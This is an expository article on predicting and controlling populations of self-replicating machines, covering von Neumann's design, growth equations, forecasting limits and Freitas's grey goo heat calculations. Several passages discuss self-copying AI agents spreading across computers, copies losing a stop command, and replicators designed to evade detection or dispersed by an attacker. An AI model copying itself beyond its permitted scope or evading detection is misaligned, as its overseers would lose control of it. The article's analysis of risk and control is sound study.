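# Predicting and Controlling Large Populations of Self-Replicating Machines

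## What is a self-replicating autonomous system, and what would it mean to predict a population of them?

A self-replicating autonomous system is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies, without a person directing each step. Such a system is called a replicator for short, and the first replicator or set of machines that starts a population is its seed. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) lists possible uses such as mining asteroids and turning seawater into fresh water. Replicators are economically attractive because whoever pays for the seed gets the rest of the workforce at little further cost. The same ability to grow unaided makes a population dangerous, because it may keep growing after its makers want it to stop.

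Suppose an engineer places one such machine, about the size of a van, on a sunny plain with ore in the ground. It digs up the ore, smelts it, casts parts and assembles them into a second machine, and then both start again. After thirty doublings there are more than a billion machines. How much could the engineer predict about the billion from knowing every detail of the first? The engineer might be able to work out how many machines there will be after a year, what they will together do to the plain, whether the latest copies will still follow the original design, or whether any of them will do something nobody intended.

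Nobody has observed a population like this. In 1981 Robert Freitas, a researcher on space and molecular machines, cited self-copying programs and simple physical devices that replicated in highly specialised surroundings. But in 2020 *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, still called a physical machine that gathers all its own raw materials "a distant dream". Forecasts about billions of physical replicators therefore rest on designs, simulations and analogies.

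The idea of a self-replicating machine is old. In 1683 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle objected to comparing animals with machines, because two watches left side by side never produce a third. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) was among the first works to seriously consider machines that reproduce and evolve. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s. In the 1950s Nils Barricelli produced self-reproducing patterns in software, and Lionel Penrose built simple self-reproducing blocks. A 1980 NASA study explored a self-replicating factory for the Moon, and K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) extended the idea to machines of molecular size. The latest candidates are AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer and that might copy themselves to other computers. *Self-Reference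 in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on von Neumann's scheme to discuss how such models might improve themselves.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce machines simpler than themselves. Living things plainly do better. To find out how, von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, imagined a reservoir full of floating parts, of about a dozen kinds. The task was to design an assembly of these parts that, once in the reservoir, would put together others exactly like itself. The solution has four components:

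- a constructor, A, which takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts;
- a copier, B, which takes any description and makes a duplicate of it;
- a controller, C, which runs A, then runs B, inserts the duplicate description into the new machine and releases it;
- a stored description, I<sub>D</sub>, of the combined machine D = A + B + C.

One cycle then goes as follows:

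D + I<sub>D</sub> → (D + I<sub>D</sub>) + (D + I<sub>D</sub>)

The scheme depends on using the description both as instructions to follow and as a string of marks to copy. If a description had to cover everything in the offspring, it would have to include a description of itself, and a description of that, without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having I<sub>D</sub> specify only D, including an empty slot where a description can go. The constructor follows I<sub>D</sub> and produces a new D with its slot empty. The copier then duplicates I<sub>D</sub> mark by mark, as it would any other string, and the controller puts the duplicate in the slot. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes the constructor as decoding what the symbols mean and the copier as repeating only their sequence. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a version in which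 copying comes before building, but the order makes no difference so long as an intact description reaches the offspring.

Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, notes that without the constructor nothing physically new appears, and without the controller nothing coordinates the work. Without the copier, the machine can still build a replica, but the replica has no instructions and is permanently inert. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) derives formally that a constructor alone has no true descendants, because its offspring carry no code.

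Living cells turned out to have a similar arrangement. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes that build proteins, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the description to the DNA itself. The match is loose, and Shirt-Ediss, considering a whole dividing cell, gives the copier's role to the spindle that pulls chromosomes apart. The double use of the description does carry over, since cells both translate their DNA and copy it untranslated.

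A separate description also makes heredity possible. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, recounts that von Neumann excluded trivial cases such as crystal growth by requiring that a replicator be able to pass on mutations. A random change in the machinery of D usually just breaks it. A change in I<sub>D</sub> passes to the offspring but is usually fatal too. However, von Neumann showed that the description can also specify an extra device F, which each machine builds alongside its copy. An error in that part of the description changes F in every later generation without stopping replication. A population of such machines can therefore drift from its design while continuing to multiply.

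The scheme works as logic. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) implements it in a network of simple on-off units and proves by computer that the copies are exact. The replicator is a stored program of 143 elementary records. It reads its description twice, once to build the next program and once to copy the description, and then passes control to the new program. The proof does not cover ore, energy or broken parts, which von Neumann had also set aside.

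### The same parts as simple machines

*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) comes closer to hardware. It presents a computer model of machines whose every movement a reader can follow. The machines are made of cubes on a three-dimensional grid, with no gravity and an unlimited supply of five kinds of block. Simple blocks are inert building material, and Dissolvable blocks are temporary scaffolding. Movers expand to twice their length and push whatever is in front of them. Gluers join neighbouring blocks. Sorters have ridges that either fit or don't fit the grooves under a passing block, which lets the system distinguish the kinds of block.

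The description is a tape whose raised and lowered edge forms a binary code. The copier has two machines. A Stick-Maker glues Simple blocks into short sticks, and a Copier presses the sticks against the tape and glues them into a second tape with the same pattern. The constructor has four kinds of machine. Sorters separate the incoming blocks, and Recyclers load each kind of block onto a carrier that fits one codeword of the tape. The Decoder then tries carriers against the tape. A carrier that fits latches on, releases its block and moves the tape along, while one that does not fit drops out. The blocks therefore come out in the order the tape specifies. The Builder glues them into rows and sheets and finally into solid machines, including another Builder.

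Lano estimates that the constructor and copier need at least 19 machines of about 120 blocks each, or 2,280 blocks, and that the tape needs 72,960 blocks. The tape estimate is rough, since one eight-block codeword for each block of machinery would take only 18,240 blocks. By either count, the tape is far larger than the machinery it describes.

The model has no finished controller, a component that Lano concludes is significantly more complex than von Neumann indicated. Lano simulated the machines individually and did not show how to arrange them, carry material between them, or start and stop them. Only about 4% of blocks reach a Sorter the right way round, and a jam in one machine can halt all the others. Lano nevertheless describes self-replication as within reach of current technology. The simulations support only the narrower claim that each separate operation can be mechanically simple.

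### Closure, autonomy and three families of replicator

Lano's blocks come ready-made and in unlimited supply, but real replicators differ in how much they must find or make for themselves. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply without outside help. Freitas and Merkle add that a system may be able to make every kind of part and still fall short of full closure, because it cannot make enough of them or make them fast enough. They report the term "vitamin parts" for items that must come from outside. Microchips are the usual example, since making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A high closure percentage can mislead, because a system that makes all but one of its essential components still stops when deliveries of that one stop. A fully closed system still takes in sunlight and ore, but collects them locally.

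Autonomy is the extent to which a system's own processes, rather than a person, determine what it does next. Shirt-Ediss distinguishes the autonomy of a self-driving car, which regulates how it interacts with its surroundings, from that of a living cell, which also continually rebuilds its own body. Autonomy overlaps with closure as Freitas and Merkle define it, since they count outside supervision as a gap in the information a system supplies for itself. But a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. A lunar factory under remote control from Earth might make nearly all its own parts and have little autonomy. A computer worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, runs without supervision but makes no hardware.

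Replicators fall into three families according to what they depend on. Machines in one family, like the van-sized machine on the plain, would gather their own materials. Proposed examples range from molecular devices to space probes. Their numbers would depend on the available ore, energy and room, and on whatever people did to stop them.

Another family of self-replicating systems consists of factories that need outside supplies. No single machine in such a factory has to copy itself, as long as the machines together can build another factory like it. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Freitas and Merkle mention, once took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car on site. To replicate, it would also have had to build copies of its furnaces, presses and railway. Anyone who controlled the supplies that a replicating factory couldn't make for itself would have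 some control over its growth.

Software replicators need processors, electricity and networks that other people own and maintain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* points out that copying a file is not self-reproduction in von Neumann's sense, because the "self" requires a system to make the copy independently of other things. Taken strictly, that standard would exclude everything, since, as Taylor and Dorin observe, every replicator relies on a suitable environment. The practical difference is how much of the copying the environment does. A worm that finds another computer, transfers its code and starts it running counts as a replicator because it does much of the copying, whereas a document that people forward to each other does none. *The Next Evolution* describes a trade-off in which a replicator that leaves more to its surroundings can be simpler, but one that controls more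 of the process can reproduce in a wider range of places.

### Emergent behaviour

A billion replicators would also affect one another. They might queue for the same ore, block each other's paths or settle into clusters. Such interactions can lead to emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole population that no member was designed to produce.

In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner reject some authors' definition of emergence as behaviour that surprises an observer who knows the system's rules. Their example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Certain small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no square moves. If emergence depended on surprise, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and never for a person who had already heard about it, even though the grid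 would behave the same way each time.

Their alternative compares the concepts in the game's rules with those needed to describe what happens on the grid. The rules mention only squares, neighbours, on and off. Describing what happens also requires concepts such as "glider" and "speed", and these mark the emergent part. By this test, a traffic jam among a billion machines is emergent, but their total weight is not, because it is a plain sum.

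A pattern can be emergent under this definition and still be predictable. For example, people have used gliders as components to build working computers inside the Game of Life. Stepney and colleagues similarly wanted billions of molecular robots to follow simple rules and together build objects large enough to see. People may become able to predict a pattern as they learn more, even though the pattern itself has not changed.

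### Four things one might predict

Predicting a population can mean forecasting its size, its average behaviour, the traits of its later generations or a single rare event. Some of these can be much easier to predict than others, even for the same machines.

A population's size depends on how long a machine takes to copy itself, how many machines break down and which resources run out. In a closed setting, the size can be predicted exactly. Norton's programs occupy a ring with a fixed number of places, and only one program runs at a time. The population therefore grows by one per generation until the ring is full, after which the whole system repeats itself. On an open plain, nobody knows the losses in advance, and small errors in the assumed growth rate compound.

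A population's average behaviour can be easier to predict than any individual's. Suppose that each machine is idle half the time, independently of the rest. Among four machines, the share that is idle typically differs from one half by 25 percentage points. Among a billion, it typically differs by less than two thousandths of a percentage point, because chance variation in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of machines. This calculation assumes that the machines behave independently. If they run the same program, they can all fail on the same day, and having more of them does not make the average more predictable.

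Later generations pose a different difficulty, because the machines themselves may have changed. After thirty rounds in which every machine copies itself once, the typical machine is fifteen copyings removed from the seed, and each copying could have introduced errors. Which altered machines become common depends on how many copies each leaves in an environment that the population is also changing. Inheritance also need not work as it does in biology. *The Next Evolution* raises the possibility of machines that pass on what they have learned or deliberately redesign their offspring.

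A larger population makes it harder to forecast a single rare event, such as one copy losing the component that makes it obey a stop command. Suppose the chance of this is one in a billion per copying. Growing from one machine to a billion takes about a billion copyings, so the chance that it happens at least once is about 63%, though nobody could predict when or in which machine. The calculation also depends on knowing the one-in-a-billion figure, and a trial run of a million copies would have only about one chance in a thousand of showing the fault.

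## How fast can a population of replicators grow?

Suppose the van-sized machine on the plain takes exactly one day to build a copy, and every copy starts building its own as soon as it is finished. There is one machine at the start, then two after a day and four after two days. If nothing breaks, the population N after a time t is

N = N<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/T</sup>

where N<sub>0</sub> is the number of machines in the seed and T is the doubling time, here one day. One machine becomes 1,024 after ten days, 1,048,576 after twenty and 1,073,741,824 after thirty. The population passes a billion on the thirtieth day, and half of the machines that exist then are new that day. The formula works in the same way whether a doubling takes a year or, as in some proposals for microscopic machines, minutes.

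### From doubling to a growth rate

Real machines would not copy themselves in step, and some would break. Let b be the average number of copies each machine makes per day, and m the chance per day that a machine is lost. In a short time Δt, N machines make bNΔt copies and lose mNΔt members. The population therefore changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − m)N = rN

where r = b − m is the net growth rate. To turn this into a formula for N, divide a day into n short steps. Each step multiplies the population by 1 + r/n, so the whole day multiplies it by (1 + r/n)<sup>n</sup>. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e<sup>r</sup>, where e is about 2.718. After t days,

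N = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>rt</sup>

The population has doubled when e<sup>rT</sup> = 2, which gives a doubling time of T = 0.693/r. A population that doubles daily has a net growth rate of 0.693 per day.

Modest losses greatly reduce the population over many doublings. If the machines keep copying at 0.693 per day but break down at a rate of 0.1 per day, r falls to 0.593 and the doubling time rises to 1.17 days. The population on day 30 is then 53 million instead of 1.07 billion, and it reaches a billion on day 35.

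The same accounting works for software. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) defines a unit as the model, memory, tools and computing power needed to set up further units. In each interval, every unit makes one attempt to add more, and some fraction of existing units disappears. If a successful attempt adds two units on average and 10% of units disappear per interval, the population grows only if more than 5% of attempts succeed. Unless the units help one another, the population's size doesn't affect this threshold, because doubling the number of units doubles both gains and losses.

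Replication time is easy to confuse with doubling time, but the two can differ even when no machines break. For space probes, Freitas and Merkle use the formula N = e<sup>t/τ</sup>, where τ is the replication time. With a replication time of one day, that gives about 10.7 trillion machines after 30 days, ten thousand times as many as daily doubling. The formula describes machines that finish copies at random moments, at an average rate of one a day. Some copies appear within hours and start building early, so the population doubles every 0.69 days. If every machine takes exactly one day to build a copy, the population doubles daily. A forecast that gives only the average replication time is therefore incomplete, because growth also depends on how much build times vary.

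### What slows or stops exponential growth

Freitas and Merkle list four conditions for continuous exponential growth. The machines need abundant materials, energy and information. They need somewhere to put their waste and products. Their shape and position must not hinder copying, and they must not die, fall prey to other machines or meet outside restrictions too often. The table below starts with one machine that makes one copy a day and changes one assumption at a time. The totals include machines that have stopped copying.

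| Assumption | Machines after 30 days |
|---|---|
| No limits | 1.07 billion |
| Each machine stops after five copies | 702 million |
| The plain can support one billion machines | 518 million |
| Each machine stops after two copies | 3.5 million |
| Only machines at the edge of the group have room to copy | 1,628 |
| Each machine stops after one copy | 31 |

**Ageing.** If each machine stops after two copies, only those built in the previous two days are working on any given day. Each day's output is then the sum of the previous two days' outputs, giving 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The population still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 1.62 a day instead of 2. With a limit of five copies, the factor is 1.97. Most members of a fast-growing population are young, so retiring the old ones removes few builders. Wear stops the growth only when machines make, on average, no more than one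 copy each.

Growth can also be limited by capping the number of generations. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA technical memorandum, analysed machines that each make a fixed number of copies, h, until generation G, when copying stops and useful production begins. The final population is 1 + h + h<sup>2</sup> + … + h<sup>G</sup>. If each machine makes ten copies, the population reaches 1.11 billion after nine generations, and at one copy a day the last machine appears on day 90. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the lunar factory study, proposed putting such a cutoff in the machines' inherited instructions. With this design, the formula holds only if every copy inherits a working counter.

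**A fixed resource.** The usual equation for growth towards a limit is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the largest population the surroundings can support. While N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At half of K the growth rate per machine has halved, and at K growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

N = K / (1 + (K/N<sub>0</sub> − 1)e<sup>−rt</sup>)

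With room for a billion machines, the population reaches half of that number around day 30 and 97% of it by day 35.

In the equation, growth slows steadily, which may not be true of machines that dig for ore. They might work at full speed until the ore ran out and then all stop at once. The population in the equation also stays at K forever. If the ore ended up locked inside broken machines and nobody recycled it, the number of working machines would peak and then fall.

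Machines that stay in place and build copies beside themselves soon block one another from copying. For square machines in one particular layout, Freitas and Merkle report a population of 2n<sup>2</sup> − 6n + 8 after n rounds of copying. This matches doubling at first, with 8 machines after three rounds and 16 after four, but the fifth round gives 28 instead of 32 because some machines have no free sides left. At one round a day, reaching a billion machines would take 61 years.

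Only the machines on the boundary can still copy themselves, and in two dimensions the length of the boundary is proportional to the square root of the area inside. The population N therefore grows at a rate proportional to √N, so it rises as the square of time. In three dimensions the boundary is a surface, so the growth rate is proportional to N<sup>2/3</sup> and the population rises as the cube of time.

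**Travel time.** Mobile machines can avoid crowding by driving to empty ground, until the edge of the population has to advance faster than they can drive. Suppose each machine needs one hectare and can drive at 10 kilometres an hour, day and night. For the population to keep doubling daily, the radius of the disc it occupies must grow at a continuous rate of 35% a day. At a radius of about 690 kilometres, the edge must advance 240 kilometres a day, which is the machines' top speed. The population reaches this limit on day 27, with 150 million machines. After that, the radius can grow by only 240 kilometres a day, and the population grows roughly as the square of time. The billionth machine still arrives less than two days later than it would with daily doubling, because most of the doublings have already happened.

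In space, the corresponding limit on the number of probes is the number of useful sites inside an expanding sphere, (4/3)πd(Vt)<sup>3</sup>, where d is the density of sites and V is the probes' top speed. This limit holds however quickly the probes copy themselves.

The equation dN/dt = kN<sup>p</sup>, where k is a constant, covers several of these cases. Growth is exponential if p is 1, quadratic if p is ½, cubic if p is ⅔, and linear if p is 0. In disease outbreaks, p varies widely. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease* (2015) gives estimates from 0.14 for Ebola in one Liberian district in 2014 to above 0.9 for smallpox in Khulna, Bangladesh, in 1972. Across the districts with the largest Ebola outbreaks, the average was 0.59 and the highest was 0.97. The disease was the same in these districts, so local conditions must have caused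 much of the variation. Exponential growth is an assumption to check for machines too, even in the early stages.

### How an error in the growth rate affects a forecast

Suppose an engineer expects the population to double daily, but the true growth rate is 10% higher. In 30 days the population goes through 33 doublings instead of 30, so there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times as many machines as expected. If the true rate is 10% lower, there are 27 doublings and an eighth as many machines as expected. The error grows exponentially, from twofold after ten expected doublings to 64-fold after sixty.

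The date at which the population reaches a given size is much easier to predict. Rearranging N = N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>rt</sup> gives

t = ln(N/N<sub>0</sub>) / r

so the time is inversely proportional to the rate. Thirty doublings take 27.3 days at the higher rate and 33.3 days at the lower one. The date is also insensitive to mistakes about the target. If the plain holds a thousand times as much ore as the engineer thought, daily doubling uses it up only ten days later than forecast.

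This reassurance depends on r being wrong by only 10%, and a 10% error in b or m can change r by much more. Suppose each machine makes 1 copy a day and the loss rate is 0.9 a day. The net growth rate r is 0.1, and the population doubles about once a week. If the loss rate is really 0.99, which is 10% higher, r is 0.01 and doubling takes ten weeks. If the loss rate is just above 1, the population shrinks. When copies and losses nearly cancel, small errors in either can make the forecast date useless too.

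### Why early counts do not reveal the ceiling

An engineer might hope to watch the first few weeks of growth and work out where it will stop. The logistic formula shows why this fails. Let N<sub>e</sub> be the number of machines that pure exponential growth would give. For a small seed, the logistic formula is then very close to

N = N<sub>e</sub> / (1 + N<sub>e</sub>/K)

The exponential curve is therefore too high by a fraction N<sub>e</sub>/K, which is about the share of the ceiling that the population has reached. With room for a billion machines, the error on day 20 is 0.1%. Someone who can count machines to within 1% would see no difference until the population reached about 1% of its ceiling, less than seven doublings before an exponential curve would reach the ceiling itself. Until then, a plain with room for a billion machines and one with room for a trillion produce practically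 the same counts.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to S-shaped curves in general. Early data can be used to estimate the growth rate well, but they contain very little information about whatever will later slow the growth. If the process is known to be exactly logistic, three perfect counts determine the whole curve. But if growth might continue at full speed until half the ceiling and only then slow down, even unlimited perfect counts below the halfway point cannot distinguish one ceiling from another. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two versions with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods produced the same curve for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Replicators could behave similarly if the first generations worked on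 rich ore and later ones had to use poor ore.

People who fit S-shaped curves too early tend to underestimate the ceiling. The fitted turning point usually falls close to the present, and the fitted ceiling close to twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had already been at least ten times that many cases. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start.

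Forecasts can improve a great deal once growth is no longer exponential. In *Weather-inspired ensemble-based probabilistic prediction of COVID-19* (2020), China's case counts stopped looking exponential on day 18. A logistic curve fitted to the first 25 days followed the full 45 days of data almost as closely as one fitted to all 45.

However, a bend may mean only that growth is slowing, not that it is about to stop. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models an epidemic in which people move in and out of confinement. Strong confinement makes infections peak and decline, while weaker confinement leaves them growing exponentially, but more slowly. The two cases can look alike while the curve is bending. When fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the country's lockdown, the model gave a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Infections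 did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the outcome does not show whether the forecast was poor. If a population of replicators under partial control slowed down, it could be similarly hard to tell whether the countermeasures were sufficient or had only lengthened the doubling time.

Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the turning point of an epidemic with certainty before it arrives. That may be too pessimistic for machines, because their ceiling can be estimated without the growth curve. A geologist could survey the ore, and an engineer could work out how much of it each machine uses. Sandberg and colleagues likewise recommend independent knowledge of the process as the main remedy. They tested this with five noisy early points from a curve whose true ceiling was 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth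 rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The test was somewhat generous, because the estimates were restricted to between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

### Why chance decides the fate of a small seed

The growth equations treat the population as a smooth quantity, but a seed of one machine either makes a copy before it breaks or does not. Let q be the probability that a single machine's line eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to the machine is a breakdown, with probability m/(b + m), or a copy, with probability b/(b + m). After a copy there are two machines, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q<sup>2</sup> if they fail independently. So

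q = m/(b + m) + q<sup>2</sup> × b/(b + m)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = m/b. When copies outpace losses, the second is the right one. For a seed of N<sub>0</sub> machines, all the lines must fail, and the probability of extinction is

(m/b)<sup>N<sub>0</sub></sup>

a standard result that Tavaré (2025), in *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics*, gives for any population with constant birth and death rates.

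Suppose machines make two copies, on average, before they break. A population seeded with one machine then has a 50% chance of dying out, even though the average population grows exponentially. With ten machines in the seed, the chance is about one in a thousand, and with twenty it is about one in a million. A one-machine trial that dies out is therefore weak evidence that the design cannot spread. These figures assume that machines fail independently. A dust storm that could disable every machine at once would make extinction more likely, especially for a seed kept in one place.

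A growing population is most likely to die out early on. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* simulates a bee population founded by one mated female. Extinction and survival were both likely, but populations that lasted two generations had a negligible risk of dying out afterwards.

Chance also affects the timing, even if no machine ever breaks. Tavaré's formulas show that when copies arrive at random, the standard deviation of a population grown from one founder is almost as large as its average. Most of that variation comes from the first few copies. If those take three doubling times longer than usual, the population stays about that far behind. In four out of five runs, the population would reach a billion between 1.2 doubling times earlier and 3.2 later than the average curve implies. Starting with 1,000 machines reduces the standard deviation to about 3% of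 the average, because the early and late starters offset each other.

The smooth equations can also overestimate the average population when growth has a ceiling. Marrec, Bank and Bertrand (2023), in *Solving the stochastic dynamics of population growth*, simulated four standard models of limited growth many thousands of times and compared the average population with the smooth curve. When the population started from one individual, the curve was too high by as much as 30%, and the error was largest around the time of fastest growth. Raising the ceiling did not remove the error, but starting with more individuals reduced it. The error arises because populations that take off early soon reach the ceiling, so they cannot make up for those that take off late.

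## Could microscopic replicators consume the biosphere before anyone reacted?

The best-known worry about replicators concerns machines too small to see. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and copying itself every 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, and they would outweigh the Earth within two days if the chemicals did not run out long before then. A later chapter considers replicators outside the bottle, where tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler called this possibility "gray goo". The machines need not be gray or gooey, but he wanted the name to emphasize that something could outcompete all of life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass.

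Drexler came to regret the phrase "grey goo", and wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that a name like "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. Drexler called the scenario an obsolete distraction, because factories made of parts that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. But Drexler accepted that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, which leaves open how fast it could happen.

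### From one machine to the whole biosphere

Freitas (2000) made the first detailed calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem. The simplest machine that Freitas considers plausible has a tiny computer and two arms for placing molecules. It contains about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kg. If each arm makes a million placements a second, 70 million placements take 35 seconds, and Freitas allows about 100 seconds for a complete copy.

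The final mass depends on carbon, since the machines would consist largely of diamond-like material. Freitas estimates that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg and are 23% carbon, which is enough for about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg of machines. If τ is the replication time, the time to get from one machine to that mass is

t = τ × ln(1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> / 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup>) ≈ 76τ

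With a replication time of 100 seconds, this takes 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. The formula assumes that every component starts working as soon as it exists, even if its machine is incomplete. If machines start work only when finished, growth takes 109 doublings, or three hours. The size of the seed matters little, since even starting with a kilogram of machines would leave 35 replication times.

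The two-hour figure means little on its own, because it assumes a machine that can digest any kind of matter, works at any temperature and acidity, and is always surrounded by food. The fastest bacteria copy themselves every 15 to 20 minutes, so by the same formula a single bacterium would take over the biosphere in about a day. Freitas points out that such bacteria can digest only certain kinds of matter and need the right temperature and acidity.

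### Wind and scarce elements

A population that starts in one place soon runs out of food there and has to travel. Freitas assumes that machines this small would drift at about the average wind speed, 10 metres a second. They would need about 30 days to cover the globe from a single release site. With N evenly spaced sites, the time falls by a factor of the square root of N, to three days for a hundred sites, six hours for ten thousand and 40 minutes for a million.

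The speed at which wind spreads the replicators limits accidents far more than attacks. An accident would presumably begin in one laboratory, and dispersal by wind would by itself lengthen the time needed to consume the biosphere from two hours to a month. An attacker could first scatter seeds from aircraft. If they were dropped at a million sites, the sites would be about 20 kilometres apart, and once the seeds were in place, dispersal by wind would add hardly any delay.

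Scarce elements are another obstacle. Published designs for a molecular gear, a pump and a positioning device contain up to 8% sulphur by weight. The human body, which Freitas uses to represent living matter, contains 0.2%, and the Earth's crust even less. A machine with that much sulphur would have to process about 41 times its own weight of living matter to collect enough for a copy. If copying slowed in proportion, each copy would take 4,100 seconds and converting the whole biosphere would take three and a half days. Freitas expects that careful design could avoid most shortages of other elements. An online essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, treats shortages as a more serious obstacle, noting that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

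### Waste heat

In Freitas's analysis, heat, rather than wind or sulphur, extends the time needed to consume the biosphere from hours to months. Rearranging chemical bonds releases energy, and Freitas assumes that making each kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat. This figure is Drexler's estimate for manufacturing without much effort to save energy.

The calculation treats the Earth's surface as a body that absorbs 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, T:

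radiated power ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> × T<sup>4</sup> watts

Without machines, the model's surface settles at 281 kelvin, or about 8 °C, which is colder than the real Earth because the model leaves out greenhouse gases. At 285 kelvin the surface radiates 9.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts more than it receives from the Sun, so machines that keep the warming to 4 °C can release heat no faster than that. Freitas's figures imply that the last doubling, in which the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere, releases about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Releasing that much heat at the maximum rate would take about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 20 months.

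Freitas chose 4 °C of warming because climate scientists would notice it immediately. The 20-month figure therefore applies to machines that limit their growth to avoid being detected through a rise in global temperature.

In a faster case, the machines warm the surface to 300 kelvin (27 °C), which limits their total heat output to 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach this limit in under two hours, when they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the biosphere. After that, twice as many machines must each work half as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas puts the last doubling at 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. The earlier ones add up to about the same time, so the final 17 doublings together take about seven months.

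The 20-month figure for the 4 °C case covers only the last doubling, whereas the seven-month figure for the faster case covers the whole heat-limited phase. The whole phase would take more than three years in the 4 °C case.

The energy total also conflicts with Freitas's estimate, elsewhere in the paper, that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. That is a fifth of what the last doubling is supposed to release. The larger figure comes from counting 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter, all in the last doubling. But Freitas defines the 100 MJ as the energy released per kilogram of finished product, and the last doubling adds only about 0.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg of machines. On that basis it releases 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, and the times shrink about eightfold, from 20 months to ten weeks and from seven months to four weeks.

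Machines could stay cooler by growing even more slowly, but they would still have to consume biomass faster than plants regrow. Freitas estimates that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass every year.

### Finney's reply

Within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney replied on an online mailing list. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed the numbers but argued that the conclusion depended on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Someone designing machines to escape notice would try hard to reduce their heat, so an estimate for designs that ignore energy use is the wrong one. By Freitas's own estimate, plants already need only 38 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks, and Drexler had suggested that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory.

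The comparison with plants supports Finney even more than it first appears to. The 38 MJ figure is per kilogram of carbon, and living matter is less than a quarter carbon, so plants need only about 9 MJ per kilogram of plant. Finney's 10 MJ per kilogram, presented as a modest improvement on biology, is roughly what biology already achieves. Using it with the smaller energy total would shorten the heat-limited phase to less than three days.

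McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, argued that machines could get around the limit without better chemistry, because they do not have to turn everything they kill into copies. If they copied themselves using a tenth of the local biomass and stored the rest in a "stomach", they would spread the destruction about ten times as fast for the same heat. McCluskey concluded that the limit should depend on the least energy needed to disable living things, which nobody had calculated.

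The main defence of the 100 MJ figure came from Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he argued that machines could be fast or efficient but probably not both. Molecules in living things mostly move by diffusion, which is slow and produces little heat. Machines that grew faster than plants would have to move molecules actively, which uses energy. Bradbury also expected early machines to be less efficient than organisms, which have had billions of years to improve.

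Bradbury's argument is persuasive against a figure of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, for which Freitas knew of no workable design, but much weaker against 10 or 30. Common gut bacteria can double in 20 minutes while turning sugar into roughly half its weight in new cells, measured dry. Sugar holds about 16 MJ per kilogram, so the bacteria release at most about 32 MJ per kilogram of new cells. They are therefore fast and at least three times as energy-efficient as Freitas's machines. Building diamond may still take more energy than building bacteria.

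### Would detection be enough?

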